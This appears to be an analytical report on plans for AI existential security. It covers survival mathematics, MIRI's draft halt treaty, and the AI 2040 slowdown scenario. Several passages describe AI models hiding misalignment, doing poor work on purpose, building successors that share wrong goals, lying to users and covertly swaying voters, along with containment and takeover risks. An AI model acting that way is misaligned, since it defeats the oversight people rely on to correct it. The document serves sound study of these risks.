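# Plans for Reaching Existential Security from Advanced AI

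## What existential security is and what a complete plan must cover

Existential security is a state in which existential risk, the risk of a catastrophe from which humanity could never recover, is low and stays low. Plans for achieving security from advanced AI are meant to describe how to get from the present to that state. The starting point is fairly clear. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) points out that companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind openly aim to build AI that exceeds human performance at most cognitive tasks. People disagree sharply about how to get from there to lasting safety, and most proposals describe only the first part of the route.

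### The main terms

The best-known account of existential risk and existential security is in *The Precipice* (2020), by the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord, which defines existential risks as those that threaten "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". Extinction is the plainest case. A permanent collapse of civilisation or an inescapable dystopia would also qualify, but a new dark age that eventually ended would not, however terrible. Writers on AI draw the boundary slightly differently. *AI Survival Stories*, by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, counts extinction, near-extinction and a loss of autonomy that leaves people unable to make meaningful choices. It excludes a world in which AI systems hold political power but still let people run their private lives. A broader definition, and the one to keep in mind for AI, also counts any permanent loss of human control over the future,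 even if daily life stays comfortable.

Ord describes existential security as "a place where existential risk is low and stays low", in a passage that the forum post *what is existential security* quotes. He divides the work into preserving humanity's potential, by getting through the dangers of the next few decades, and protecting it, by building lasting safeguards so that institutions can handle new dangers from the start. Reaching existential security is the first step in Ord's strategy for humanity, before a "long reflection" on what to do with the future.

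Superintelligence is AI that greatly outperforms the best humans at nearly every cognitive task. This is close to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 definition, which *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025) quotes. Expert-level AI is about as capable as the best human experts across fields, but not far beyond them. An intelligence explosion is very fast AI progress caused by AI systems doing AI research. Cappelen and colleagues describe how AI systems with roughly human ability can work on better AI, with each improvement speeding up further improvements. They add that the danger may not require superintelligence, since millions of human-level AI systems in charge of much of the economy and its weapons could be enough.

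An AI system has intent alignment if it tries to do what its operator wants. This leaves open what the operator wants and who the operator is, so a system that faithfully serves a would-be dictator is intent-aligned. (Cappelen and colleagues use "alignment" differently, for goals that keep an AI system from destroying humanity.)

Compute is the processing power of specialised chips. Engineers measure the compute used in a training run, the process that produces an AI model, in FLOP, which are single arithmetic operations. Because the chips for large models are scarce and extremely hard to make, compute is one of the few ingredients of AI that a government could hope to track. Proposals to restrict AI include halts and slowdowns. A halt is an enforced stop to the development of more capable AI, with no fixed end date. A slowdown is an enforced limit on the speed of progress that still lets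 capabilities rise. "Pause" can refer to a halt or to a stop within a slowdown.

### Why surviving one dangerous period is not enough

Ord estimates that existential risk was about one in a hundred in the twentieth century and is about one in six in this century. He expects it to be higher still in later centuries if humanity's power keeps growing faster than its wisdom. These are one person's estimates, which he offers as open to revision, but the argument that follows from them doesn't depend on the exact figures.

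Let r₁ be the chance of an existential catastrophe in the first century, r₂ the chance in the second century if humanity gets that far, and so on. The chance of surviving n centuries is then a product:

S(n) = (1 − r₁) × (1 − r₂) × … × (1 − rₙ)

If the risk r is the same every century, the chance of surviving n centuries is (1 − r)ⁿ, which shrinks towards zero as n grows for any r above zero. At a constant risk of 1% a century, the chance of survival is about 90% over ten centuries and about 37% over 100. At a constant one in six, it is about 16% over ten centuries.

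Now suppose the risk starts at 10% and halves each century. The chance of surviving is then 0.9 × 0.95 × 0.975 × 0.9875 and so on, which levels off at about 0.81 because the terms quickly approach 1. This world starts with ten times the risk of the one with a constant 1%. Its cumulative chance of survival is lower for the first twenty centuries but higher from the twenty-first on.

Long-term survival requires more than a risk that keeps falling. Suppose the risk of existential catastrophe is 1/10 in the first century, 1/11 in the second, 1/12 in the third, and so on. The risk falls every century and approaches zero, but the chance of surviving n centuries is 9/10 × 10/11 × 11/12 and so on, which simplifies to 9/(n + 9). That chance is about 8% after 100 centuries and approaches zero in the long run.

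| Risk per century | Survival after 10 centuries | After 100 centuries | For ever |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant, one in six | 16% | practically 0 | 0 |
| Constant, 1% | 90% | 37% | 0 |
| 1/10, 1/11, 1/12 … | 47% | 8% | 0 |
| 10%, then half as much each century | 81% | 81% | 81% |
| 1%, then a tenth less each century (Ord's example) | 94% | 90% | 90% |

*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) gives the general condition, using a continuous-time hazard rate, the probability of catastrophe per unit of time. Adding up the hazard over the whole future gives the cumulative risk X, and the chance of surviving forever is e^(−X). That chance is above zero only if X is finite. The risks add up to 20% in the halving case, but their sum grows slowly without limit in the 1/10, 1/11, 1/12 case. So security requires risk to keep falling fast enough for X to be finite and small.

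The future may not be endless, however, so a constant risk can count as secure if it is extraordinarily low. For example, *what is existential security* calculates that a risk of one in 100 trillion per year would add up to about 1% over a trillion years. Nobody proposes to reduce the risk from AI to that level in a single step.

The same mathematics applies to halting technological progress. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's basic model, a civilisation that freezes its technology at any level with a positive hazard rate stays exposed to that hazard for ever, so catastrophe is eventually certain. In a later version of *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the growth rate that minimises risk is typically above zero and may be high. This is weaker evidence against pausing AI than it looks, because their "technology" includes both dangerous and protective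 inventions, and they say the result does not cover speeding up or delaying one technology alone. A pause on AI is not stagnation in their sense if safety research, monitoring and institutions all improve during it, but a halt during which nothing else improves is, and it would not amount to existential security.

Anyone who thinks existential risk is high today and still hopes for a long future is relying on what Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, calls the time of perils hypothesis, which holds that risk is high for some number of centuries and then drops to a low level if humanity survives. Thorstad thinks the hypothesis is probably false. In his model, if the risk is 20% per century, humanity has a 64% chance of surviving two perilous centuries and an 11% chance of surviving ten. A long future requires the dangerous period to be short and the risk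 after it to be very low, so a plan for AI has to achieve both.

### Seven steps

A complete plan must answer seven questions. The list is original to this report and combines issues that the plans in the following sections raise separately.

1. What starts the plan, and who agrees to it? Without an answer there is no first move, and a government that would gladly stop if its rival stopped has no reason to go first.
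2. How do the parties enforce the limits? An agreement without verification, the means by which one party checks that another is keeping it, favours whoever runs a covert project, a secret AI programme in breach of the agreement.
3. What do they use the gained time for? A pause that yields no new knowledge returns the world to the same problem later, possibly with an overhang: compute or research ideas that have piled up and could speed up progress if the pause ended suddenly.
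4. What test permits further progress? If nobody has set one, the pause lasts until political patience runs out, whatever the state of the science.
5. Once AI is intent-aligned, what prevents misuse, conflict and seizures of power? AI that does as its operator wishes strengthens every operator who has it, including the worst, so a plan that ends with alignment ends too early.
6. Who finally holds authority? If the plan leaves this open, authority falls to whoever controls the strongest AI systems at the time, and the result may be lock-in, an arrangement of power or values that becomes practically irreversible.
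7. What keeps risk low afterwards? A plan that lowers risk once and then holds it level leaves the chance of survival sliding towards zero, as in the 1% case above.

The test finds missing parts, but a plan that answers every question can still be bad if its answers are unrealistic. A step does not count as answered if the plan only hopes that somebody will work it out later, though some steps concern conditions so far from the present that a detailed answer would be guesswork.

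On the first step, concern about the risk may not be enough to produce agreement. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two states, a frontrunner and a laggard, that each choose whether to pause. Each has a threshold of catastrophic risk above which pausing is its best response, and this threshold depends on the size of the capability gap and the rival's policy. The two thresholds can differ, and a laggard that sees a small chance to overtake a responsible frontrunner may continue. The model uses a 15% risk of catastrophe, based on expert surveys. In the largest survey, which covered more than 2,700 researchers, between 38% and 51% gave at least a 10% chance of extremely bad outcomes. A plan that relies on shared alarm therefore needs a reason to expect both sides to be above their thresholds at the same time.

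Even willing parties may fail to agree because they don't trust each other, so the first step depends partly on the second. *AI Tools for Existential Security* (Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt, 2025) describes agreements that every decision-maker would accept if each could be sure that the others would comply. It suggests that AI systems might serve as inspectors that do not leak the secrets they see. Enforcement also has to last. Cappelen and colleagues, who consider a period of a few thousand years, argue that a ban on more powerful AI would have to be an equilibrium, which no party gains by leaving. They also worry that any line between permitted and forbidden systems would be fuzzy.

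A pause reduces risk more if it is used for safety research. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) splits the danger from AI into a state hazard, which comes from running systems at a given level of capability, and a step hazard, which comes from rapid jumps to higher levels. Its baseline, with no attempt to control the pace, gives a 75% chance of catastrophe over the whole takeoff, with half of the hazard from each source. A pause removes the step hazard immediately, but the state hazard continues at the frozen level and falls only as safety knowledge grows. In the paper's worked example, one year of safety research multiplies the hazard at every later level by about 0.36. Applied to the entire baseline, that factor would reduce the 75% chance to roughly 39%, not counting the risk during the pause year itself. These figures depend on the paper's calibration and are not forecasts. The model's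 structure is more persuasive, since it shows that the hazard would be the same at the end of a pause as at the beginning if safety knowledge did not grow.

A complete plan needs a way to decide when AI development can continue, because more research alone does not settle that. Barnett and Scher, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that favours an international halt, would keep the halt in place until the field has "justified confidence" that progress can resume without catastrophic risk, which they think could take decades. A complete plan would also specify who judges whether that standard has been met, and on what evidence. The judgement gets harder at handoff, when humans rely on AI systems to do safety research, or to hold authority, without being able to check everything the systems do. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt hope that automated research could turn alignment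 from a practically impossible task into one that can be solved with enough compute, but somebody would still have to decide how far to trust the results.

Technical success stops helping at steps 5 and 6. Barnett and Scher rate four scenarios by their risk of loss of control, misuse, war and bad lock-in. For a US government project to build advanced AI first and control it worldwide, they rate the risk of misuse as low, but the risks of war and lock-in as high. Even the halt they prefer has a middling risk of lock-in, though they rate its other three risks as low. The ratings are the researchers' own judgement, but they reflect a real tension, because institutions strong enough to hold back everyone else's AI could also be abused. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt see a smaller version of this tension in their own proposals, because tools that help groups coordinate could also help small cliques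 gain and keep power, or commit humanity to choices before it is wise enough to make them.

The two most familiar proposals cover only part of this list. "Pause" names an action for step 1 and, with inspections and penalties, covers part of step 2. "Regulate the companies" names a government that can act and gives it some means of enforcement, but only over the companies within its reach. Neither proposal by itself specifies what the time is for, when to resume, who should control the AI that eventually arrives, or why the risk would stay low after that. Barnett and Scher list "Not a complete strategy" among the drawbacks of the halt they favour.

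## An international halt until superintelligence can be built safely

Barnett and Scher described the halt they favour only in outline. In November 2025 the Technical Governance Team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published a draft treaty of fifteen articles. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose that the United States and China lead a coalition to stop AI from becoming more capable until researchers know how to build superintelligence safely, which might take decades. Their 2026 conference version keeps the same limits and links the treaty to a public statement from late 2025. Tens of thousands of people had signed the statement, which called for a ban on superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus on its safety and strong public support.

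### The case for stopping

Developers create a modern AI system through an automated training process rather than by writing its behaviour line by line. The process adjusts hundreds of billions or even trillions of numbers, called weights. Researchers cannot reliably tell from the weights why a system made a choice or how it would act in an unfamiliar situation, and they cannot edit the weights to install a chosen goal. Scher and colleagues conclude that developers are not on track to solve alignment before superintelligence arrives. As evidence, they cite easier problems that developers had not solved by late 2025 despite their best efforts. Users could still craft inputs that got around a model's safeguards, and models still exploited loopholes in their tasks and lied to users.

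People learn from accidents with most technologies, but a superintelligence with the wrong goals could permanently disempower humanity, either to stop people from building a rival to it or as a side effect of pursuing something else. The hardest alignment problems probably appear only in systems that capable, so researchers would first encounter them when nobody could correct a mistake.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI go further in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, arguing that building superintelligence with anything like present methods would lead to human extinction. The case for the treaty doesn't depend on such certainty, because Scher and colleagues consider even a 10% chance of extinction intolerable. By comparison, they say, nuclear regulators impose strict precautions against accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill millions of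 times fewer people.

That comparison is a strong argument against racing ahead, but whether a halt is better depends on how likely it is to fail and what happens if it does. Suppose a race carries a 10% chance of catastrophe. Suppose also that a halt has a 30% chance of collapsing into a worse race, which carries a 15% chance of catastrophe, and that if the halt holds, superintelligence is eventually built with a 2% chance of catastrophe. The total risk with a halt is then 0.3 × 15% + 0.7 × 2%, or 5.9%. With these invented figures, a halt is safer unless its chance of collapse exceeds about 62%. Someone who thinks collapse is likelier than that, or much more dangerous than assumed here, could oppose a halt even if they agree with everything Scher and colleagues believe about alignment.

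A halt in one country would achieve little. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. If the United States and China both stopped but did not enforce the halt elsewhere, the next competitor would probably catch up within a couple of years. These estimates are based on the gaps between countries' AI models in 2025 and cover only the time needed to reach the current frontier. Scher and colleagues say it is unclear how much longer it would take to get from there to superintelligence.

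They also want to stop well before the danger point because nobody knows where it is. Scher argues for this in a talk, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, which contrasts stopping soon with continuing right up to that point. Developers can't reliably predict what a model will be able to do before they train it. Once a dangerous model exists, governments have to control how people run it as well as how they train new ones, which requires much more intrusive monitoring. For people who don't yet want a halt, Barnett and Scher argue that it should be uncontroversial that humanity should be able to stop AI development if it decides to, and that governments should therefore build the legal and technical means in advance.

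### The draft agreement

The United States and China would be the first members of an Executive Council that decides by consensus. Other powerful states could join later. A Coalition Technical Body would coordinate inspections and propose changes to the limits, and any council member could veto a proposal. In an emergency, the body's Director-General could change some limits immediately, but the changes would lapse after thirty days unless the council approved them. Scher and colleagues give the two governments this much power because no agreement could work without them, and because a small council can act quickly. They expect nearly all other states to join the agreement, some for access to AI chips and some under threat of sanctions. Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips, could take part without signing, just as it already accepts nuclear inspections without being a party to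 the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

The treaty's main limits are on the compute used in training and the number of chips in one place. It measures chips in H100-equivalents, a unit named after an Nvidia data-centre chip.

| Activity | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| New training run up to 10²² FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| New training run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | US and Chinese inspectors must approve it; approved techniques only |
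| New training run above 10²⁴ FLOP | Illegal, apart from specific exemptions |
| Further training of an older model, above 10²³ FLOP | Illegal |
| Up to 16 H100-equivalents | Allowed outside monitored sites |
| More than 16 H100-equivalents together | Only at declared, monitored sites |

The ban starts below the level that developers had already reached in 2025. The Chinese company DeepSeek used about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train its R1 model, and between 50 and 100 models had exceeded 10²⁴ FLOP by the middle of that year. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit to leave a margin for better algorithms. They cite the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which required navies to scrap ships they already had. Older models have a separate limit because developers have published the weights of many of them. Governments cannot recall the published copies, but they can try to stop anyone from making them much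 more capable.

The chip limit follows from the training limits. At half their peak speed, sixteen H100s perform roughly 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations per second, so they would reach 10²² FLOP in about a week but take two years to reach 10²⁴. Someone could use a small unmonitored cluster for some training that should have had approval, but breaking the ban with one would be very slow. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and few hobbyists own that many.

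Limits on compute would not be enough, because better algorithms let developers achieve the same result with less. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a system that takes 10²⁴ FLOP to train today would take 10²² after a little over four years, which the sixteen unmonitored chips could perform in a week. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of about seven. An entirely different approach to AI might need far less compute from the start.

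The agreement would therefore restrict research that makes general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train. It would also restrict research on training AI across scattered sites, making AI chips more efficient and improving how they are manufactured. The Technical Body would either ban each restricted topic or classify it as controlled, which would let researchers continue under supervision. Inspectors, intelligence agencies and whistleblowers would look for hidden chips and illegal research.

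Much of today's AI would stay legal. People could go on using existing models, including current chatbots, and companies could keep their chips as long as inspectors could monitor any large clusters. Chip factories could keep operating under supervision. The draft encourages work on specific applications such as medical diagnosis, drug discovery, climate modelling and self-driving cars, and the Technical Body could exempt some of this work from the training limits.

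The treaty would have no end date. A state could leave after twelve months' notice, but it would first have to surrender or disable its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. If it then worked towards superintelligence, other states could respond with sabotage or, as a last resort, military strikes. These terms are much harsher than those of most arms-control treaties. Scher and colleagues justify them by arguing that a single violation could kill everyone.

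They accept that neither government was worried enough in mid-2025 to sign such a treaty, so they sketch six stages that could lead to it. They present the sequence as a hypothetical example, not a recommendation.

1. The US and Chinese leaders issue a joint declaration on responsible AI. Among other things, they promise not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and they begin to track chips.
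2. Officials open secure channels, exchange confidential yearly reports on their most consequential AI systems, and notify each other before large training runs.
3. The two governments negotiate the limits and test inspection methods.
4. The full agreement takes effect.
5. The world works on the problems it must solve before anyone can safely build superintelligence.
6. The world applies the solutions and builds it.

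The early stages cost little and would give inspectors information they will need later. They also take time, and Scher and colleagues argue elsewhere that delay makes a halt harder to enforce, since there will be more chips to find and more capable models to monitor. In August 2025 they judged that existing models were not obviously able to speed up the creation of superintelligence by doing research themselves. Once that changes, inspectors must check what existing models are doing as well as whether anyone is training new ones. The sketch has no dates, so governments can't tell from it how long they can safely spend on the first three stages.

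### Costs and objections

Scher and colleagues concede that their agreement would sacrifice the benefits of more capable AI, give up the US lead, risk leaks of sensitive information to inspectors, impose losses on industry and financial markets, and create some openings for authoritarian rule. They do not quantify these drawbacks. The exemptions for medicine and other specific uses would preserve some of the benefits, but a more general system might make discoveries that specialised ones cannot, and patients would wait decades for those.

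The worry about authoritarian rule is serious because the treaty would concentrate AI chips in known places and have governments keep track of researchers. Scher and colleagues reply that the present course is worse. They argue that a private company will probably build superintelligence first and that, if the system obeys its makers, perhaps one to ten people will control the most powerful technology in the world. They also note that governments already inspect nuclear plants, restrict exports and keep some nuclear research secret. Their reply is a good one to anyone who defends the present race, but it is less convincing against other plans that would also put AI under shared control. The safeguards they suggest, such as narrow legal powers and transparency, would need much more detail to reassure critics.

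Another objection is that a short pause might be enough if AI systems could do the alignment research. Scher and colleagues think this might work if developers were far more cautious than they are today, but they would not rely on it. The first expert-level systems may be too weak to solve the problem quickly, and more capable systems are more dangerous to create. Researchers would also need either to trust these systems or to get useful work from them without trusting them, and Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could be confident of doing either. They accept that a pause of about five years might reduce the risk substantially, but they want a treaty that can last for decades because nobody knows how hard alignment is and leaders can end a long halt early.

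Some people would rather build defences and adapt, as societies do with most technologies. Scher and colleagues answer that some weapons, possibly including biological ones, are much cheaper to use than to defend against. Even where defenders eventually gain the advantage, attackers may have it for a while. Software, for instance, may stay vulnerable for some time after AI systems become able to attack it.

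The draft does not resolve a difficulty with its restrictions on research. It requires states to report accidental discoveries of banned methods to the Technical Body's research division, where every party has a representative. If someone discovered a way to build superintelligence with few chips, the public might never learn of it, but the US and Chinese governments would. One participant raised this objection to a similar proposal for secrecy in the online discussion of a different plan, the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (2026). Once both governments knew the method, each could run such a system in secret, and the halt would last only if both were too frightened to cheat even when they could do so undetected. That takes much more conviction than signing a treaty. Secrecy could still delay the discovery, and it would keep the method from everyone else.

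Other critics might find the agreement too lenient because it leaves the chips in existence. A government that broke the treaty could start using its chips quickly, leaving others little time to respond. If the coalition destroyed the chips and the factories that make them, rebuilding might take a decade or more. Scher and colleagues chose to keep the chips because they are useful for running existing AI, and because Scher and colleagues believe inspections and a credible threat of enforcement would deter violators.

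### Two other versions of a halt

*A Narrow Path* (2024), by Andrea Miotti, Tolga Bilge and colleagues, set out a similar strategy earlier, in three phases. The first, "Safety", aims to prevent anyone from developing superintelligence for 20 years, through national laws against dangerous developments such as AI systems that improve other AI systems. In the second, "Stability", states build international institutions strong enough to keep those controls in place despite rivalry between governments and attempts to evade the controls. The third, "Flourishing", uses the time to develop a science of intelligence, including ways to measure it, so that engineers can build transformative AI that stays under human control.

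The 20-year target gives governments a definite period to plan for, which the MIRI draft lacks. Whether AI will be safe to build in year 21 still depends on the scientific work. However, Miotti and colleagues treat lasting institutions as a separate phase, which makes clear that a temporary ban needs a more durable replacement.

Plan S is a shutdown option inside *AI 2040*, whose main recommendation is a slowdown. In the discussion of its release by the AI Futures Project, one of the scenario's authors called Plan S a serious proposal that might even be better than the main plan, but said that it was worked out in less detail and that its story ended ambiguously. One participant preferred a version that would try to gain more than 25 years. Participants also discussed enhancing human intelligence during the halt, which the author had left out as less important than its supporters believe.

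Critics of Plan S worry that the agreement will eventually break down and the race will restart where it left off. To prevent this, one participant proposed destroying many of the existing chips, the chip factories and the machines that equip them. The scenario's author thought this might be as good as the main plan or better, but warned that it could help a covert project. A covert project with 100,000 chips has little advantage while the world is full of monitored data centres, but it might be decisive once the world has dismantled its chips. In the author's example, negotiations over how to restart AI are still dragging on in 2040, when a covert project that has made its algorithms ten to a hundred times more efficient since 2030 is only a few years from automating AI research. The author did not claim to know which effect would be larger, but the example shows how destroying chips could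 make a halt less safe.

### From a halt to lasting security

Of the seven steps in a complete plan, the MIRI draft covers enforcement (step 2) most thoroughly. Nine of its fifteen articles deal with training, chips, research, inspections, disputes or penalties. For getting started (step 1), it proposes inexpensive early measures but relies on leaders becoming much more alarmed than they were in 2025. It names no event or incentive that would move the two governments from exchanging information to accepting limits.

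Scher and colleagues propose using the time gained (step 3) for alignment research and for work on economic and geopolitical disruption, misuse and the concentration of power. The list is sensible, but it has no milestones and does not assign the work to anyone. The halt would also make some alignment research harder, because researchers could study existing models but could not train and examine more capable ones without an exemption.

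This creates a problem for the test for allowing further progress (step 4). Scher and colleagues suggest that the coalition might lift the restrictions once alignment researchers have a years-long record of solving problems and agree that their methods would work on superintelligence. They would also want strong controls on misuse and a globally monitored project to build it. But they argue that the hardest problems will appear only in very capable systems. If so, a long record of success with weaker systems would be poor evidence about superintelligence, unless researchers also had a theory explaining why their methods would still work. *A Narrow Path* comes closer to naming what is missing, since a science of intelligence might supply that theory, but nobody can promise one within 20 years.

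The suggested conditions are also absent from the treaty's articles, so its most important decision, when to end the halt, depends on the political judgement of two governments. The Executive Council could amend the agreement by consensus, and it could approve higher training limits without a formal amendment. The two founding members could therefore agree to resume development before researchers had met any scientific standard, perhaps out of impatience. Either could also refuse to end the halt after researchers had met the standard, for instance because it expected to lose the competition that followed.

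Preventing misuse, conflict and seizures of power after alignment succeeds (step 5) gets even less attention. Scher and colleagues say that leaders "may also wish" to require progress on these problems before they lift the restrictions, so the requirement is optional. The danger is limited during the halt because no one has a superintelligence to abuse, but it returns as soon as someone builds one that does what its operator wants. A globally monitored project would be better than a secret national one, but monitoring would not settle what the project's AI should do.

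The draft doesn't say who would finally hold authority (step 6), and only the Executive Council would be in a position to decide. Its original members are the two states with the most to gain from controlling superintelligence, and other countries could join only on terms those two accept. A council designed to stop superintelligence from being built might be a poor choice to govern it, especially for the countries and people it doesn't represent.

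Finally, a plan must keep the risk low afterwards (step 7). The staged sketch offers only a promise that the world will maintain "safety and coordination mechanisms" once it has built superintelligence. Continuing to track chips would probably be useful, because one safe superintelligence would not stop somebody else from building an unsafe one. But the inspectors in the draft are human officials checking systems less capable than themselves, and their successors would have to supervise, or rely on, systems far more capable than they are.

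## A verified US–China slowdown that keeps building AI up to expert level

Under the MIRI treaty, people would have to solve alignment without being able to study or get help from systems much more capable than today's. *AI 2040*, which the AI Futures Project published on 9 July 2026, also relies on an agreement between the United States and China, but it would let AI keep improving under joint supervision until it matched the best human experts. Those systems would then work on alignment for years before anyone built superintelligence. No other published plan sets out the route in as much detail. The scenario is 90 pages long, with chapters for individual years and more than a dozen supplements.

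Thomas Larsen led the work on *AI 2040*, which he wrote with Romeo Dean, Brendan Halstead, Eli Lifland, Ryan Greenblatt and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the organisation. *AI 2040* is a recommendation, unlike the group's earlier scenario, *AI 2027*, which forecast how an uncontrolled race might go. It assumes that the US government makes the choices it recommends, then tries to predict what would follow, including how China would respond. In an August 2026 interview with Lawfare, Kokotajlo said that many plans prove unworkable once somebody spells out in detail how to carry them out.

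The authors have revised the scenario several times since July. Unless otherwise dated, the figures below come from the text as it stood on 4 October 2026, which *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026) describes.

### From a deal in 2029 to superintelligence after 2040

In the scenario, AI is the biggest issue in the 2028 US presidential election, and in 2029 the president proposes a joint slowdown to China, which agrees. Without the deal, companies would reach superintelligence around 2030. The authors consider China's agreement plausible because its leaders would have their own fears about unemployment, instability and loss of control. Scott Alexander (2026) points out in *Introducing Plan A* that China would also be behind, so an enforced tie would favour it. Alexander wrote some passages of the scenario but is not one of its authors.

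The first measures are crude but easy to check. Chip makers and the owners of large data centres declare their major purchases and sales, and each government sends inspectors to the other's sites. All new training stops, but people can keep using existing models. By the end of the year, each side is confident that the other is hiding no more than about 1% of AI compute. Most of the world then joins an organisation called the Consortium. In Alexander's July account, existing chips move to data centres that both sides can audit, and factories send new chips straight there.

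Training restarts in 2030 under a shared ceiling on capability. Existing companies still build and sell the models. The two governments raise the ceiling at the same time and rate, so neither can gain a lead by taking more risks. AI improves through the range of human ability until 2035, when it equals or surpasses top experts in every field. The Consortium then stops capabilities from rising further.

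Huge numbers of expert-level systems now work on alignment, but people don't yet know whether they can trust the results. A system with the wrong goals might do poor work on purpose, or design a successor that shares its goals. Researchers therefore use whatever useful work they can get from these systems to build ones they can trust with more of the research. Meanwhile, operators keep the systems contained in secure data centres. The authors expect containment to work for expert-level AI but not for superintelligence. In Alexander's best case, researchers replace today's systems with a more mathematical kind of AI and prove that it is aligned, or at least that it will accept correction.

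In 2040 people begin to hand authority to AI. Alexander describes a limited transfer, in which elected and party leaders continue to make policy but aligned AI has the final say over the most dangerous powers. If a leader attempted a coup and ordered a nuclear launch, for example, the AI controlling the missiles would refuse. The scenario itself goes further, with institutions handing over so much authority that humans could no longer shut the AI systems down. A careful build-up to superintelligence then resumes. In the story this happens soon after the transfer, but Alexander says the timing is only for narrative flow, and that people should wait until 2100 if the aligned systems say they need that long.

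### Four principles and the dangers they address

Kokotajlo gave Lawfare a ranked list of the dangers of building superintelligence: loss of control, concentration of power, World War III, unemployment, and bioterrorism. The Consortium adopts four principles in response.

"Buy time" is mainly an answer to loss of control. In an interview recorded in late July (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026), Kokotajlo argued that a few months of extra safety work would probably not be enough. A capable system with the wrong goals might realise that it was misaligned and hide this until it no longer needed to, so developers couldn't find the problem by testing and fix it as they do with ordinary faults. Developers might also change the basic design of AI several times on the way to superintelligence and have to repeat some safety work each time. And some safety measures may slow training.

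Under total research transparency, companies publish nearly everything about how they train models and what happens in their research data centres. Customers' conversations stay private because companies serve customers from separate data centres that are poorly suited to training. Publication makes it easier for outsiders to spot unsafe methods and also addresses the concentration of power. Kokotajlo gives the example of a chatbot with 100 million users that secretly promotes its maker's favourite candidate. A court or legislature would find this hard to discover today, but if training were public, the company would struggle to hide the steps that made the chatbot do this.

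Wide diffusion of AI is another safeguard against concentrated power, and it should also make war less likely. When research is public and the pace is limited, dozens of companies in many countries catch up with the leaders. Kokotajlo thinks it matters that they are in different countries, since a government could nationalise every company within its borders. A country with its own advanced AI has less reason to fear that a rival will dominate it, and so less reason to attack. But diffusion makes terrorism harder to prevent, because more people have access to powerful tools. As a partial remedy, Alexander describes restricting the most advanced AI-driven industry to special economic zones that all the parties monitor.

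The authors include reversibility in case the deal collapses. By 2034 the scenario has 60 billion H100-equivalents of compute, more than 200 times what its figures imply for the agreement's early months. Kokotajlo's rough guess is that ten times more compute makes AI research about three times faster, so 200 times more would make it about 12 times faster. If the final stretch to superintelligence would have taken a year at the start of the deal, it could take a month in 2034.

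To avoid leaving the world in a more dangerous race than the one it escaped, the two governments fit new data centres with switches that either side can use to destroy the chips. As a simpler backup, the United States builds data centres in Mongolia, where China could easily seize them, and China builds them in Canada, where the United States could do the same. Each owner would rather destroy its chips than lose them to its rival. The hope is that a crisis would then end with the loss of hardware rather than a war. Destroying the chips would not fully return the world to where it was in 2029, because people would still have the published research and perhaps copies of the expert-level models.

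By the same principle, the Consortium prefers to improve AI through larger training runs rather than better algorithms, because people can switch off a data centre but cannot recall an algorithm once it has spread.

### Why the authors reject a faster or slower pace

In a supplement, Lifland compared the main options open to the United States. The time in the table is how long it takes to get from AI that automates coding to AI capable of taking over the world. The two chances of a good outcome are Lifland's median estimates, assuming the government attempts the given option starting in early 2029. The last column gives the range of five authors' estimates of how likely each option is to happen.

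| US strategy | Time | Chance of avoiding a takeover by misaligned AI | Chance of a great future | Odds that it happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race at nearly full speed | 1 year | 25% | 10% | 25–50% |
| Leading company spends some of its lead on safety | 1.1 years | 40% | 20% | 10–20% |
| Domestic regulation without sabotage | 1.5 years | 45% | 25% | 8–25% |
| Sabotage China's programme to gain time | 2–3 years | 50% | 25% | 8–15% |
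| Verified slowdown with China | 6 years | 72% | 42% | 3–15% |

Lifland is "very much not confident" in the exact numbers but is confident that the verified slowdown is substantially better than the faster options. Extra time can't fully explain the differences in outcome, because the second strategy takes only about a month longer than the race but has a 15-percentage-point higher chance of avoiding a takeover. Presumably a company that chooses to slow down also makes a greater effort on safety. The race and the verified slowdown differ much more in resources than in time. The race provides 500,000 H100-equivalent-years of compute for safety work, while the verified slowdown provides 100 billion, 200,000 times as much.

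The authors argue against going slower than this more on political grounds than on technical ones. They expect any agreement to break down eventually. Alexander cites the START treaties, which limited US and Russian nuclear weapons for decades until the two countries let the last one expire in 2026, and the nuclear deal with Iran, which barely lasted two years. A longer slowdown would also give a covert project more time to succeed, and improving technology might eventually let people train dangerous AI on ordinary university computers. Alexander adds, in an argument the authors left out of the main text, that a longer delay prolongs humanity's exposure to other dangers that AI could help reduce, such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics.

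These are good reasons not to waste time, but they also count against *AI 2040*. Its agreement has to last from 2029 to 2040, much longer than the Iran deal did. Kokotajlo says the plan allows the pause to continue indefinitely if alignment is still unsolved in 2040. An indefinite pause would be just as exposed to political breakdown as the MIRI halt, but in a world with far more compute and AI already at expert level.

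The authors expect much faster progress on alignment in return. Kokotajlo doubts that human researchers could solve it in a decade on their own, but thinks a billion aligned AI researchers working at 100 times human speed might do it in a few years. A full halt would give up this help. The authors believe the choice between their main plan and Plan S, the shutdown option, depends on how long a US–China deal could last and how hard alignment is. Someone who expects a deal to last many decades, or who doubts that people could ever safely rely on alignment research done by AI, has good reason to prefer the halt.

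### Growth, income and work

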